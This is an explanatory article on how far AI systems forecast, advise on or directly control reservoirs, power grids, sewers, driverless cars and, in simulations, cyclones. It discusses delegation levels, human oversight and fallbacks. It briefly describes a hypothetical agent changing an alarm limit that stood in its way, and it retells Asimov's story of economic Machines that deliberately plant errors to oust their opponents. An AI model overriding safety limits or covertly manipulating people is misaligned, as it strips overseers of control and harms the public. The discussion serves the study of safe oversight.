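# AI control of weather, economies and critical infrastructure, and the risks of handing it over

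## What does it mean to put an AI system in control of infrastructure?

Critical infrastructure is the set of systems, such as power, water, transport, communications and finance, whose failure would seriously harm public safety or the economy. Automatic devices have regulated parts of it since the age of steam. AI systems extend that automation to choices that skilled people used to make, such as how much water a dam should release ahead of a storm. Some writers have imagined AI systems making such choices for whole national economies and for the weather. Giving an AI system the authority to choose or carry out actions that people used to decide on is usually called delegation.

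In discussions of AI and infrastructure, people use "control" for software that forecasts a flood, software that recommends opening a gate, and software that opens the gate itself. The consequences of a mistake differ a good deal among the three.

### One gate, before a flood

Lake Mendocino, in northern California, lies behind a dam that the US Army Corps of Engineers finished in 1959. The lake should be low when a storm arrives so that it can catch the flood, but high when the rains end so that it can supply drinking water and keep the river running for salmon through a dry summer. Operators balance these conflicting needs by repeatedly deciding how much water to release and when.

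A control loop is a repeated cycle in which a controller, either a person or a program, measures a system, predicts what it will do, chooses an action and measures again. At a reservoir, instruments measure the lake level, the rainfall and the flow of the river above and below the dam. The controller uses these measurements and a weather forecast to estimate how much water will arrive over the next few days. Tomorrow's storage equals today's storage plus the inflow minus the water released through the gate, ignoring evaporation and smaller losses. The controller can set only the release, so it compares several possible releases, picks one and moves the gate. A few hours later, new measurements show whether the lake behaved as predicted, and the cycle starts again. Because the cycle repeats, a poor forecast does little harm if the next measurement reveals the error while there is still time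 to open the gate further.

To pick the best release, an automated controller needs an objective, the quantity it is built or trained to raise or lower. *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a set of simulated tasks for testing trained controllers, includes such a dam. Each day the controller chooses how much water to release and receives a score, with separate terms for meeting the day's demand and for avoiding overflow. Its objective is the sum of those scores over time. Somebody has to decide how many days of short supply are as bad as one overflow, and the controller then makes trade-offs accordingly. The score doesn't account for salmon downstream unless somebody adds a term for them.

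### Measurement, actuators and authority

Any controller needs enough measurement to know what state the system is in, actuators strong enough to affect it significantly, and the authority to use them. An actuator is the physical or legal means by which a controller changes the world, such as a valve, a trade order or a cloud-seeding aircraft. At Lake Mendocino, for example, managers had to secure all three separately, and people made the decisions throughout.

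The storms that fill the lake were hard to measure because they are atmospheric rivers, long bands of water vapour that weather satellites often observe poorly. Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *New forecast-informed decision-making tool implemented at Coyote Valley Dam and Lake Mendocino* (2025) describes how aircraft and drifting buoys now collect the missing data. Decisions to release water rely on five-day river flow forecasts from the National Weather Service, according to *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations (FIRO)*, a page from the local flood control district.

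Control is also limited by what the physical equipment can do. According to a handout from NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, operators can keep extra water in Lake Mendocino if forecasters expect no major rain for several days and the water can be moved past the flood-prone towns downstream before the next storm. The extra water is at most 11,650 acre-feet, or about 14 million cubic metres. Releasing all of it within a five-day forecast requires an average flow of about 33 cubic metres per second, on top of whatever the river is bringing in. If the outlet or the channel below cannot carry that much, operators cannot release the water in time, even with a perfect forecast.

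The authority to act on forecasts came last. Under the operating rules written in the 1950s, operators had to release water to make room for the next storm regardless of the forecast. The partners in the forecasting programme ran virtual trials, then began applying the method to the dam in 2017 under temporary permissions from the Corps. The Corps did not write the method into the dam's manual until October 2025. The manual now lets Corps staff hold the extra water at their discretion when the forecast allows. Scripps Institution of Oceanography reports, using the programme's own figures, that the method raised storage by 19 percent in 2020, the third driest year in a 127-year record. CW3E's *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations*, from the Scripps centre that helps lead the work, puts the total gain at the lake at about 54,500 acre-feet by March 2026. For eight years, then, the forecasts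 and the gate were good enough to use, but operators had no standing permission to use them this way. The Corps decides on releases from the space it reserves for floods, and the county water agency decides on releases from the supply below it, so an AI system would need authority from both to run the whole lake.

People who supervise an automatic controller are themselves part of a control loop, so they too need both information about the system and the means to act on it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named cybernetics, the study of control and communication, compared the lack of either to an illness. A paralysed patient cannot move, while a patient with locomotor ataxia has sound muscles but falls because he cannot sense where his limbs are. Wiener's concern was that an operator may have an off switch within reach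 and still lack the information to know in time when to use it.

### Degrees of delegation

In the most limited form of delegation, the AI only gives advice. For example, reservoir software in the Chinese port city of Ningbo combines rainfall forecasts with current water levels to recommend how much water to release before a storm, updating this recommendation every five minutes, according to Global Times' *Chinese cities turn to AI forecasts, smart radar networks* (2026). A complete flood calculation for the river basin used to take five to ten minutes and now takes five to ten seconds.

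At the next level of control, the AI prepares the command to the gate and a person confirms it. At the one above, the command goes through after a set delay unless somebody stops it. At the highest level, the AI acts alone, and people learn from the record what it did.

The largest change comes when a system goes from needing human approval to acting unless a human vetoes it, because this reverses what happens when nobody responds. If the operator of a dam is asleep or busy with another emergency, a system that needs approval leaves the gate where it is, while a system subject to veto moves it. Neither is safer in general. Before a flood, a gate that stays shut because nobody answered the telephone may be the worse outcome. A veto also works only if the operator has time to use it. A reservoir fills over hours or days, so operators can discuss a decision before it takes effect, but parts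 of a power grid can fail within a second, which is too fast for a person to veto the system's response.

Researchers have drawn up finer scales. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them from Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who devised ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea equipment, to the levels now used for self-driving cars. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) has the most convenient recent version for AI software. It names each level after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and, at the top, observer. These levels fit infrastructure imperfectly, because the paper's running example is a research task at a desktop computer, where waiting for an answer does little harm, and its "approver" is consulted only about certain risky actions.

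Their main argument, that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, still carries over well. A developer can require a very capable system to ask before every step, or let a crude one run unattended on a narrow job, so better AI does not by itself force anyone to supervise less. But a utility may stop paying for supervision once the software is usually right, and the formal level of autonomy can overstate how much control people have. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of autonomy scales, lists over-reliance as a risk at the first level. A dispatcher who receives a new recommendation every five minutes, and has no independent way to check it that quickly, may end up passing it on unchecked.

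### Control, influence and dependence

An AI system controls a gate, in the strict sense, when its output moves the gate unless somebody intervenes. It has influence when its output changes what people decide to do with the gate. The European weather centre ECMWF's *AIFL* (2026), an AI model that predicts river flow around the world, is a clear case of influence. It helps reservoir managers plan but has no connection to any gate. Advice like that in Ningbo is a stronger form of influence. Systems whose actions need a person's approval are a borderline case. Approval is a real check if the person sometimes refuses, but if nobody has refused in years, it is close to a formality and the system is close to being in control.

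Dependence is how badly a service suffers when the AI system stops, and it can grow even when the system controls nothing. Suppose a water authority has stopped doing its own flood calculations because the software is faster. If the software fails just before a storm, the staff can still operate every gate but don't know how far to open them. A machine can also have full control with little dependence, as when an automatic gate has a hand wheel beside it and a keeper who practises using it. The hand wheel and the keeper are a fallback, the simpler way of running a service when the AI system is switched off. Whether people can take back control depends on how well fallbacks hold up after years of disuse.

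### Fixed rules, trained controllers and AI agents

Most automation in infrastructure is older and simpler than AI. *Interpretable Compound Flood Forecasting with Evidence-Graded Explanations* (2026) describes a typical example, a simulated tidal barrage that drains a reservoir into the sea. Its three groups of gates open at reservoir levels of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 metres, provided the reservoir is more than 0.15 metres above the sea. When the sea is too high for that, seven pumps start one after another as the water rises. An engineer can read these rules in a minute and work out what the system will do in any situation. It can still fail, since the thresholds may be wrong for a storm the designers never considered, but it will fail the same way each time, and an engineer can find the reason in the rules.

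A trained controller gets its policy from data or practice. One common method is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. Trial and error on a real dam would be unsafe, so the practice takes place in simulation. *Safe and Near-Optimal Gate Control* (2026) trains a controller in a simulated water system for a set of gates on the Danish west coast, which staff now operate by hand under general operating principles. The controller uses weather forecasts and must meet hard requirements, such as not moving the gates when the water levels on the two sides differ by a metre or more. In the dam task of *Gym4ReaL*, also a simulation, a controller trained by reinforcement learning managed the water better over a year than the expert rules it was compared with.

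*Accurate, Efficient, and Explainable Deep Learning Approaches for Environmental Science Problems* (2026) uses two neural networks to schedule gates and pumps rather than copying past operators, because the historical record includes the gate schedules that led to floods. The first network learns from history what water levels follow from a given schedule. The second proposes schedules, and training adjusts it until the first predicts neither flooding nor wasted water. The risk now lies in the first network's predictions, which the second depends on and which are least trustworthy for extreme storms missing from the record. As with the barrage, an engineer cannot find the flaw by reading the policy, because it is a large table of numbers.

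An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out many steps by itself, using software tools. An agent told to keep the town dry and the lake full could read forecast bulletins, query the gauges, write a small program to compare releases, message the operators of the next dam, and issue the gate command. It might also change an alarm limit that stood in the way, if it had enough access to the operational technology (the computers and devices that directly run physical equipment). Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy, the extent to which a system is designed to run without its user, from agency, which depends on the tools it has for acting on an intention. A trained gate controller may have complete autonomy and almost no agency, because it runs day and night but can only set a release. A few hard limits can therefore constrain it, even though nobody can read its policy. An agent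 can take any action its permissions allow, and the people who set those permissions may not have thought of every use.

### Where the idea came from

The fear of dependence came first, in E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909). People live alone in underground cells, where a worldwide Machine supplies air, food, light and conversation. The Machine destroys them without any hostile intent. Each worker knows part of it, but "there was not one who understood the monster as a whole". When small defects appear in the music and the bath water, the inhabitants complain, then get used to them. Then the repair committee admits that the repair system needs repair. The authorities have already abolished the respirators that once let people visit the surface, so the inhabitants have no fallback and die when the Machine stops.

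Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", the last story of *I, Robot* (1950), imagines control through influence. Four Machines, one for each region of the globe, direct the world economy. They were developed over ten rounds, with each machine brain helping to calculate a more complicated successor, and have advanced "beyond the possibility of detailed human control". Small errors appear, such as a surplus of steel and a two-month delay to a canal. The Machines cannot enforce their instructions, and the world's chief executive suspects that an anti-Machine society is ignoring them. His adviser, the robot psychologist Susan Calvin, replies that the Machines don't need enforcement, because they use every act of disobedience as data and allow for it in advance in the next instruction. She concludes that the errors are deliberate, and just large enough to remove the Machines' opponents from their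 posts. Asimov leaves open whether this is a disaster. Calvin thinks it may be wonderful, because humanity was always at the mercy of economic forces it did not understand.

Five years later the mathematician John von Neumann (1955), in *Can We Survive Technology*, treated such control as a practical prospect. He expected computers to take on industrial process control and economic planning. He also thought deliberate intervention in the climate would come within a few decades, for instance by spreading a thin layer of coloured matter on ice to melt it, at a cost comparable to building the railways. He saw prediction as the main difficulty and believed science was close to overcoming it. The proposal was typical of the Cold War, when, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Climate Modification Schemes*, the military funded research on cloud seeding and related ideas, much of it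 secret. Von Neumann worried about the political effects. Measures taken in one region could alter the weather a quarter of the way round the globe, which would tie nations' affairs together more closely than the threat of nuclear war had, and the knowledge behind the most constructive scheme would also serve for climatic warfare. He thought a ban on such technologies neither workable nor likely.

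Von Neumann had assumed that human reaction times set the pace of most large undertakings, but Wiener's 1960 essay considered cases where they do not. After 10 to 20 hours of training, programs that learned to play checkers could already beat the person who wrote them, using tactics the programmer had not foreseen. People might understand a fast machine's methods only long after it had finished the job. Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory that a computer runs for maximum output. The owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener warned that where people cannot step in before the action is complete, the goal they give the machine has to be the one they actually want, and not "a colorful imitation" of it. He added that the same problem arises whenever two controllers on very different time scales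 have to act together, even if the machine is the slower one.

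## How much of the power grid, water supply and transport do AI systems run today?

At the end of 2026, AI systems forecast and advise in a growing number of power grid control rooms, but they operate very little of the equipment. AI plays a similar role in water supply, though it also controls some valves and blowers. On the roads, driverless cars carry paying passengers. How much AI runs in each sector depends partly on how capable it is, but also on how fast a service can go wrong, whether a simpler device already does the job, and how much damage one mistake can do.

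### How a grid stays in balance

The wires of a power grid store almost no energy, so power stations must produce as much power as customers are using at every moment. In most stations, a turbine turns a generator in step with the others on the network, at a speed that makes the current alternate 50 times a second (50 hertz) in Europe and 60 times in North America. When a large station fails, the remaining turbines make up the missing power from the energy of their own rotation until they receive more steam or water, so they all slow down together.

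How quickly they slow depends on how much energy the rotation holds. Engineers measure this with the inertia constant, H, which is the number of seconds for which the spinning machines could supply the system's full rated power from their rotation alone. A 30-gigawatt system with an H of five seconds holds 150 gigajoules. If it loses 2 gigawatts of supply, the rotation gives up 2 gigajoules every second, or 1.3 percent of the total. Rotational energy goes with the square of the speed, so the speed falls by half that percentage, about 0.67 percent a second. In general, with f0 as the normal frequency:

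rate of change = f0 × lost power / (2 × H × system size)

Here the initial rate of fall is 50 × 2 / (2 × 5 × 30), or about 0.33 hertz a second, so the frequency would reach 49 hertz in about three seconds if nothing responded. Wind farms, solar panels and batteries connect to the grid through electronics and usually add no such inertia, so H falls as they replace conventional turbines. With an H of 2.5 seconds, the same loss would bring the frequency down to 49 hertz in about a second and a half.

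An operator could not read the alarm in that time, let alone approve a response. Grids therefore divide the work by speed.

| Time available | Action | What decides it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A few seconds | Turbine valves open; relays cut off some customers | Fixed rules in local devices |
| Seconds to minutes | Selected plants raise or lower output | A fixed formula in the control centre's computers |
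| Minutes to an hour | Plants receive new output targets | Optimisation software that operators supervise |
| Hours to months | Plants start up or shut down; equipment goes out of service for repair | People, using forecasts and studies |
| Years | Companies build lines and connect new customers | Planners, using simulations |

Most of the AI in grid operations works in the last three rows, where people have time to check it.

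### What fixed rules already do

In the first row, simple devices took over from humans long ago and already have the highest degree of delegation, so AI would not be taking over from a human.

A governor opens a turbine's valve in proportion to the fall in grid frequency. With a common setting, a fall of 2.5 hertz would take a plant from idle to full output, so a fall of a quarter of a hertz raises output by a tenth of the plant's capacity, if it has kept that much in reserve. If the governors are too slow or the reserve is too small, relays in substations disconnect customers in blocks. In mainland Europe, they disconnect the first block at 49 hertz. Each relay needs only its own measurement of the frequency, so it works even if every communication link is down.

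The relay cuts off the same block of customers wherever the fault is, whether or not doing so helps. A trained controller with measurements from the whole network could improve on this by cutting off fewer people, choosing the places where it helps most, or discharging batteries first. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington State lists a project called HADREC, which applies reinforcement learning to real-time emergency control. In simulations that Qiuhua Huang and colleagues at the laboratory published in 2020, a trained controller decided how much load to drop at which substations when voltage failed to recover after a fault. Unlike the relay, such a controller depends on communication links and on the range of emergencies in the simulator. Since nobody can veto a wrong action within three seconds, an engineer would probably want to keep the old relays as a backup.

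### Twenty-seven seconds in Iberia

The blackout that hit mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, which AI did not cause, was a cascade, a failure that spreads because each part that fails puts more load on the parts that remain. According to the energy-industry publisher Enlit, Britain's system operator attributes it to several circumstances that together pushed the voltage too high and set off a cascading shutdown of generation. The timeline from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, puts the first large loss of generation, near Granada, at 12:32:57. The next came 19 seconds later, and the whole system was down eight seconds after that.

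High voltage made generators disconnect to avoid damage. Some of them had been holding the voltage down, so it rose further and more generators disconnected. The relays that cut off customers when frequency falls worked, but they were designed for a different emergency, and cutting off customers tends to raise the voltage because it reduces the load on the lines.

Operators did have a chance to act earlier, in the half hour before the collapse, when they saw power swinging back and forth between Iberia and the rest of Europe. They damped the swings by switching in more lines and reducing exports to France, but both measures also raised the voltage. An AI adviser that worked out such side effects within a minute or two might have been more useful that day than a faster relay. British policy has a similar goal. *Interim AI Adoption Plan* (Yu, 2026), written by the UK government's AI Champion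 for clean energy, proposes training a model on real control-room data and on simulations of rare events, with the Iberian blackout as the example. Nobody knows yet whether such a model would have given the right advice at 12:15 on a day unlike any in its training data.

### Earlier tests of direct control

The best-known case of an AI system moving from advice to direct control is in the cooling of Google's data centres, outside the power grid. Pumps, chillers and cooling towers remove heat from the computers, and they interact in ways that are hard to capture in a formula. In 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained neural networks on past sensor readings to recommend settings, and reported that this cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40 percent. At first, operators had to check and apply the recommendations.

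In 2018 Google let the system act by itself. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of many combinations of settings, discarded those that broke a safety limit or whose outcome it could not predict confidently, and sent the best of the rest to the site. The site's own control system checked the instructions again before carrying them out. Operators could switch off AI control at any time, which returned the plant to its ordinary rules. Savings were about 12 percent at first and about 30 percent after some months. These savings were smaller than in 2016, but the baselines may not be comparable, and Google had deliberately confined the system to a narrow range of operation. The risk was also limited, because Google owned the building, the computers and the AI, and a bad choice of settings takes minutes to warm a hall.

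Tests on the grid itself took place in simulation. In 2019 the French transmission operator RTE began a series of contests called Learning to Run a Power Network. An AI agent ran a simulated grid in five-minute steps and had to keep lines from overloading as demand changed and equipment failed. It could change the output of generators or, at much lower cost, reroute power by switching connections inside substations. Human operators use rerouting sparingly because there are far too many combinations of connections to study by hand. One of the 2020 contests added an opponent that attacked the lines.

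In contests to run simulated power grids, the winning agents were trained by reinforcement learning, usually combined with other methods. Many left the grid alone until a line came close to its limit, then tested the neural network's proposed actions in a simulator. A later contest also scored agents on whether they warned a human operator before they got into trouble, and limited how much of the operator's attention they could take up. The contests showed that trained controllers could find useful switching actions that people overlook. However, every agent had a simulator that matched its grid exactly, while real operators work with imperfect models and with measurements that can arrive late or not at all.

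### Control rooms in 2026

In 2024 the US Department of Energy judged that AI was unlikely to control the grid autonomously any time soon. AI systems have become far more capable since, but that judgement still holds. Yu's plan, which draws on more than 80 survey responses and 40 interviews, describes letting some grid functions run autonomously within set limits as "neither mature nor commonplace anywhere in the world today". It lists tools to "control and operate the grid" among the most prominent uses respondents named, but calls the use of AI partial.

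The most advanced deployment with published details is in California. CAISO, the state's main grid operator, also monitors reliability for much of the western United States. Power companies there need its approval before they take equipment out of service, because two repairs that are harmless separately can overload a line when they coincide. CAISO receives more than 500 new requests a day for generators and 200 for transmission equipment, and about 3,000 outages are in progress at any time. Its paper *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* describes a pilot in which language models would help to verify these requests. Khuhro, an executive at OATI, the company that built the system, reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that it has since gone into daily use.

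Several AI agents share the work. One reviews the next day's requests overnight, compares them with past outages, checks the modelling and the effect on the market, and flags anything odd. Another answers questions about operating procedures and cites the passages it relies on. A third watches critical outages and raises an alert if conditions change. The nightly run covers more than 500 requests in under eight minutes. Analysts used to spend a combined 40 hours or so a day on this review.

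The agents' role is advisory, since reviewers see the evidence and make the decision. Khuhro reports how fast the agents work but not their error rate or how often reviewers overrule them, so it is unclear how much of a check the reviewers' approval provides.

Other operators use AI for similar support. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the operator of most of the Texas grid, describes using machine learning to improve forecasts and give operators recommendations in real time. One fault can set off so many alarms that the important one gets lost, so several tools sort them. EPRI (2026), the US power industry's research institute, offers an assistant that ranks alarms and answers questions about them in plain English. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents a similar tool from the National Laboratory of the Rockies that runs on a local computer,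 so grid data need not leave the site. Britain's grid operator, NESO, has built a prototype called Volta to support control-room decisions (*AI First design discovery and prototyping*).

These tools stop at advice partly because language models still make errors that matter in a control room. At the conference panel Khuhro describes, Alex Anderson of the Pacific Northwest laboratory said that the models invent categories of data and sometimes write a query in the wrong language. His remedy is to have the agent call the conventional software that calculates power flows, then rerun the standard check of what would happen if any major component failed. Accountability is another obstacle. An expert interviewed in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) said that most utilities would not be able to trace an AI system's inputs, actions and reasons afterwards.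 Yu adds that projects stay in trials because the benefits of AI often go to the whole system, while the company that installs it bears the cost and the risk.

Direct control has gone further in people's homes. Yu cites the British company Kraken as an example of AI-enabled technology that Britain can export. Its software schedules the charging of customers' electric cars so that each is ready by the time its owner has set. One badly timed charge has no effect on the grid, but 300,000 cars drawing 7 kilowatts each use 2.1 gigawatts, slightly more than the supply lost in the example above. An error that started them all at once would seriously disturb the grid, even though no single charger counts as critical infrastructure.

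### The Genesis Mission

The largest public effort to go further is the Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy programme that gives AI systems access to the computers, data and instruments of its 17 national laboratories. According to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), the first year's total is 297 projects across all fields of science. The grid projects are meant for planning and advice. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, lists tools to manage grid operations, support operators in real time and speed up the studies that decide whether a new power plant or large customer can connect.

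These connection studies have become a bottleneck, partly because of AI's own demand for power. The programme aims to make the decisions up to 100 times faster, according to POWER Magazine. Brookhaven Lab has $14.2 million over three years to build a model that quickly simulates what happens when large new loads join the grid. A mistake in such a study can lead a utility to build the wrong line or connect a customer it cannot serve, but engineers have months to find it.

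A proposed national AI platform for grid operators comes closer to operations (PNNL, 2026). Nine laboratories are to develop it and train it on control data, past emergencies and stress tests, and grid operators will then test it. Marcelo Elizondo, one of its technical leads, gives the example of market decisions that operators may have as little as three hours to make. Three hours is a short time for a person to review a great deal of data, but ample time to question a recommendation. The programme also supports real-time AI for utilities in Alaska, according to the project list of the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR).

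Only one of these efforts clearly aims at direct control. Larson (2026), in *Microsoft’s $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center*, reports that the department and Microsoft are using AI to automate nuclear reactor control at national laboratories.

Governments nevertheless expect more autonomy. *AI deployment in electricity networks* (Yu, 2025), a review whose final report appeared in September 2026, recommends clear governance for it. The minister McCluskey promised a British strategy for AI in energy in 2027. In the United States, the National Academies scheduled a workshop on AI in the electricity system for October 2026. Saman Zonouz, a security researcher helping to plan the workshop, wants a grid that keeps running safely when an AI system fails or an attacker takes it over, according to Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future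 of AI* (2026).

### Water

Water systems give people more time to respond. A treatment plant, for example, holds water in tanks while bacteria or chemicals clean it. Yet the water projects of 2026 are cautious too. The reservoir software in Ningbo only gives advice, and the trained controller for the Danish gates still runs only in simulation.

Direct control has a longer history in sewers, which can overflow within minutes of a cloudburst. South Bend, Indiana, began installing sensors in its sewers in 2008 and later added valves that open and close automatically. The software works like a market in which parts of the network bid for the space left in the main pipe. It optimises using rules that engineers wrote, rather than having a trained model choose the actions. The city reported that the system and related improvements cut sewage overflows into the river by about 70 percent.

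Some sewage treatment plants use trained models to control the blowers that supply air to the bacteria. These blowers can use half of a plant's electricity. The supplier Xylem reported energy savings of about 30 percent on aeration at Cuxhaven, in Germany, from software that uses neural networks to set the air supply. As with Google's cooling, a poor setting takes effect slowly, instruments in the tank detect it, and the plant's older controls can take over.

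### Railways and roads

Trains on the Lille metro have run without drivers since 1983, and they need no AI. The track is closed to other traffic, the control system monitors every train's position, and a fixed rule keeps each train at least a braking distance behind the one ahead. At traffic lights, AI is mostly used to make recommendations. Google's Green Light project, for example, uses driving data to suggest new timings, which city engineers can accept or reject. Google estimates that the changes can cut stops at a junction by up to 30 percent.

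City driving is different because nobody can write a rule in advance for every cyclist, double-parked van and police officer's hand signal. A car must recognise these and respond within about a second, which again leaves no time for human approval. Relays and governors can't do this, so delegation to trained AI has gone further on the road than anywhere else in critical infrastructure.

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs the largest American driverless taxi service, with more than half a million rides a week in November 2026. Its cars can request help from remote staff in confusing situations, but the software still controls steering and braking. When a power cut in December 2025 knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco, so many cars sent requests for confirmation at once that staff responded late, and some cars stood still in the road.

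Waymo's safety figures are the strongest evidence that any AI system in direct control of infrastructure brings benefits. The company found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). It did the analysis itself, and the result depends on how well it matched the human drivers to the streets its cars use, but imperfect matching alone is unlikely to explain such a large reduction. The distance is still too short for a reliable comparison of deaths. American roads see about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have had only about three over that distance.

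Crash rates also leave out some failures. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that no collisions or injuries resulted. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. The cars kept running on city streets, and people who needed the freeway could drive or find a human driver. California could impose the ban at short notice because little of its traffic depended on Waymo.

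## Could AI systems steer the weather?

Unlike power grids, sewers and taxis, the weather has no actuators built to control it. A mature hurricane is also too powerful to stop by force, because water vapour condensing in it releases heat at roughly 600 terawatts, well over a hundred times the world's average electricity generation. Proposals for steering the weather rely instead on small pushes that the atmosphere would amplify, and AI weather models run fast enough to search through a great many possible pushes. As of the end of 2026, researchers have steered storms only in simulations, and crews in the field can do little more than get extra snow or rain out of some clouds.

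### Why a small push might be enough

Von Neumann expected in 1955 that good prediction would open the way to control. Eight years later the meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed why prediction would stay difficult. In his simplified model of heated air, two runs that began almost identically soon had nothing in common. Such a system is chaotic, which means that tiny differences in it grow quickly and long-range prediction fails. A common measure of the growth is the finite-time Lyapunov exponent:

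exponent = (1 / T) × ln(difference after time T / difference at the start)

Errors of the size found in today's forecasts double about once a day, according to *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026). At that rate, an error grows 128-fold in a week. A deliberate change to the atmosphere can grow in the same way, so a change made a week early might need less than a hundredth of the strength of one made on the day of the storm. But the forecaster's errors also grow 128-fold in that week, and the change is useful only if somebody knows which way it will send the storm.

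Much smaller errors grow even faster, because they start in thunderstorms, where rising air can change completely within hours. When Selz and Craig changed the starting state of a detailed physics-based model by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty, the differences in wind energy grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. More precise measurements therefore bring less and less benefit. In their physics-based simulations, useful prediction ended after 12 or 13 days, no matter how exact the starting state was. This is the butterfly effect in the strict sense, and it limits how far ahead anyone could aim a push to change the weather.

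A control loop can avoid part of the problem. The controller doesn't need an exact forecast on Monday of where the storm will be on Sunday if it can push, measure the result and push again.

### Steering a toy atmosphere

Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, worked out a way to test this idea on a computer. Their atmosphere was Lorenz's 1963 model, which has only three variables:

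dx/dt = 10(y − x)
dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y
dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Plotted as a curve, the solution looks like a pair of butterfly wings. It loops around one wing, where x is mostly positive, then crosses at irregular times to the other, where x is mostly negative. The aim of the experiment was to keep the solution in one wing, as a stand-in for keeping the weather out of a dangerous pattern.

1. One run of the equations served as "nature". The controller could not see it directly.
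2. Every eight time steps, the controller received measurements of x, y and z with random errors of about 1.4.
3. It combined these with its earlier forecasts to get three equally plausible estimates of the current state, known as an ensemble. The method, an ensemble Kalman filter, gives forecasts and measurements weight according to how uncertain each is. The resulting estimate was typically off by 0.32.
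4. It ran each estimate forward for about four loops around a wing. If all three forecasts stayed in the right wing, it did nothing.
5. If any forecast crossed over, the controller took the difference between a member that crossed and one that did not, scaled it to a fixed small size, and added it to nature at each of the next seven steps. Then new measurements arrived and the cycle began again.

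With pushes of size 0.05, nature stayed in its wing in 39 of 40 runs, each 8,000 steps long. Pushes of 0.02 succeeded in only two runs. Pushes of 0.5 succeeded in 21, because large pushes did harm when they were not needed. Random pushes did not work, and forecasts shorter than about two and a half loops rarely gave enough warning. When the controller could change only y or only z, pushes slightly above 0.04, about 3 percent of the measurement error, were enough. So a controller can steer with pushes much smaller than its uncertainty about the system if it gets the direction right often enough.

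The pushes look less tiny when compared with the system's own motion. Under control, nature moved about 0.58 per step, so a push of 0.05 made up nearly a tenth of that movement, and the controller repeated the push seven times before measuring again. The forecasts also used exactly the same equations as nature, which no weather forecaster can do.

Larger toy models gave similar results. *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model* (Sun, Miyoshi and Richard, 2023) used small pushes to avoid extreme events in a model whose variables represent weather at points around a circle of latitude, even though the controller could observe only part of the model. *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (Sawada, 2024) then replaced the comparison between two ensemble members with a calculation that uses every member. This method, called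 ensemble Kalman control, can handle systems with far more than three variables.

### Weakening a simulated cyclone

Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, applied the method to a tropical cyclone in a physics-based weather model. The algorithm, which involves no neural network, chose when and where to intervene by minimising a cost:

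J(x) = ½ (x − m)ᵀ P⁻¹ (x − m) + ½ (r − h(x))² / R

Here x is the state of the atmosphere after a proposed push, and m is the best estimate of its state without one. P describes how much the ensemble members differ and which of their variables rise and fall together. The first term therefore penalises large pushes, especially where the members agree closely. In the second term, r is the target pressure at the storm's centre, h(x) is the model's forecast of that pressure an hour after the push, and R sets the weight given to hitting the target.

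Forecasters minimise nearly the same expression when they fit a model to real measurements. Ensemble Kalman control uses the target in place of a measurement, as if a barometer already showed the desired pressure. If the target is a higher central pressure in a cyclone, and ensemble members with drier air at a certain spot tend to have higher central pressure an hour later, the calculation prescribes drier air at that spot without needing a separate rule about how cyclones work.

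The simulated sea was 2,000 kilometres square, on a grid with points 5 kilometres apart. Sawada and colleagues made 101 versions of the cyclone, picked one at random to represent the real storm and used the other 100 as the ensemble. Once the storm was mature, the controller intervened every hour for 72 hours. The central pressure in the model's lowest layer, which differs from sea-level pressure, began at about 955 hectopascals. The target was 960, since a higher central pressure means a weaker storm. The controller could only remove water vapour, only from the lowest layer, and only within 500 kilometres of the eye.

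The most effective places to dry the air were about 250 kilometres from the centre. Cutting the moisture there by about 0.5 grams per kilogram of air weakened the thunderstorms in the eyewall, the ring of tall cloud around the eye. They released less heat, so the core cooled and the strongest winds dropped substantially.

Sawada and colleagues also tested how few places the controller could change and still weaken the storm. A setting called λ discards every change whose size, relative to the uncertainty at that point, falls below a given fraction of the largest. At λ = 0 the controller changed nearly every grid point near the storm, and at 0.925 it changed only small patches. The storm eventually weakened by a similar amount, but took longer with fewer interventions. At 0.95 the storm did not weaken. They leave the success rate for later work, so it is unclear how reliably even the settings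 that worked here would weaken other storms.

Each hour's intervention could cover less than 1,000 square kilometres, compared with around 100,000 for earlier proposals to cool the sea. But removing 0.5 grams of water vapour per kilogram of air from the lowest 500 metres over 1,000 square kilometres would take out nearly 300,000 tonnes, and the controller would have to do this again in a new place an hour later. Sawada and colleagues suggest spreading a thin chemical film on the sea, which can halve evaporation under ideal conditions. However, wind and waves break up such films, and the sea is rough 250 kilometres from the centre of a cyclone.

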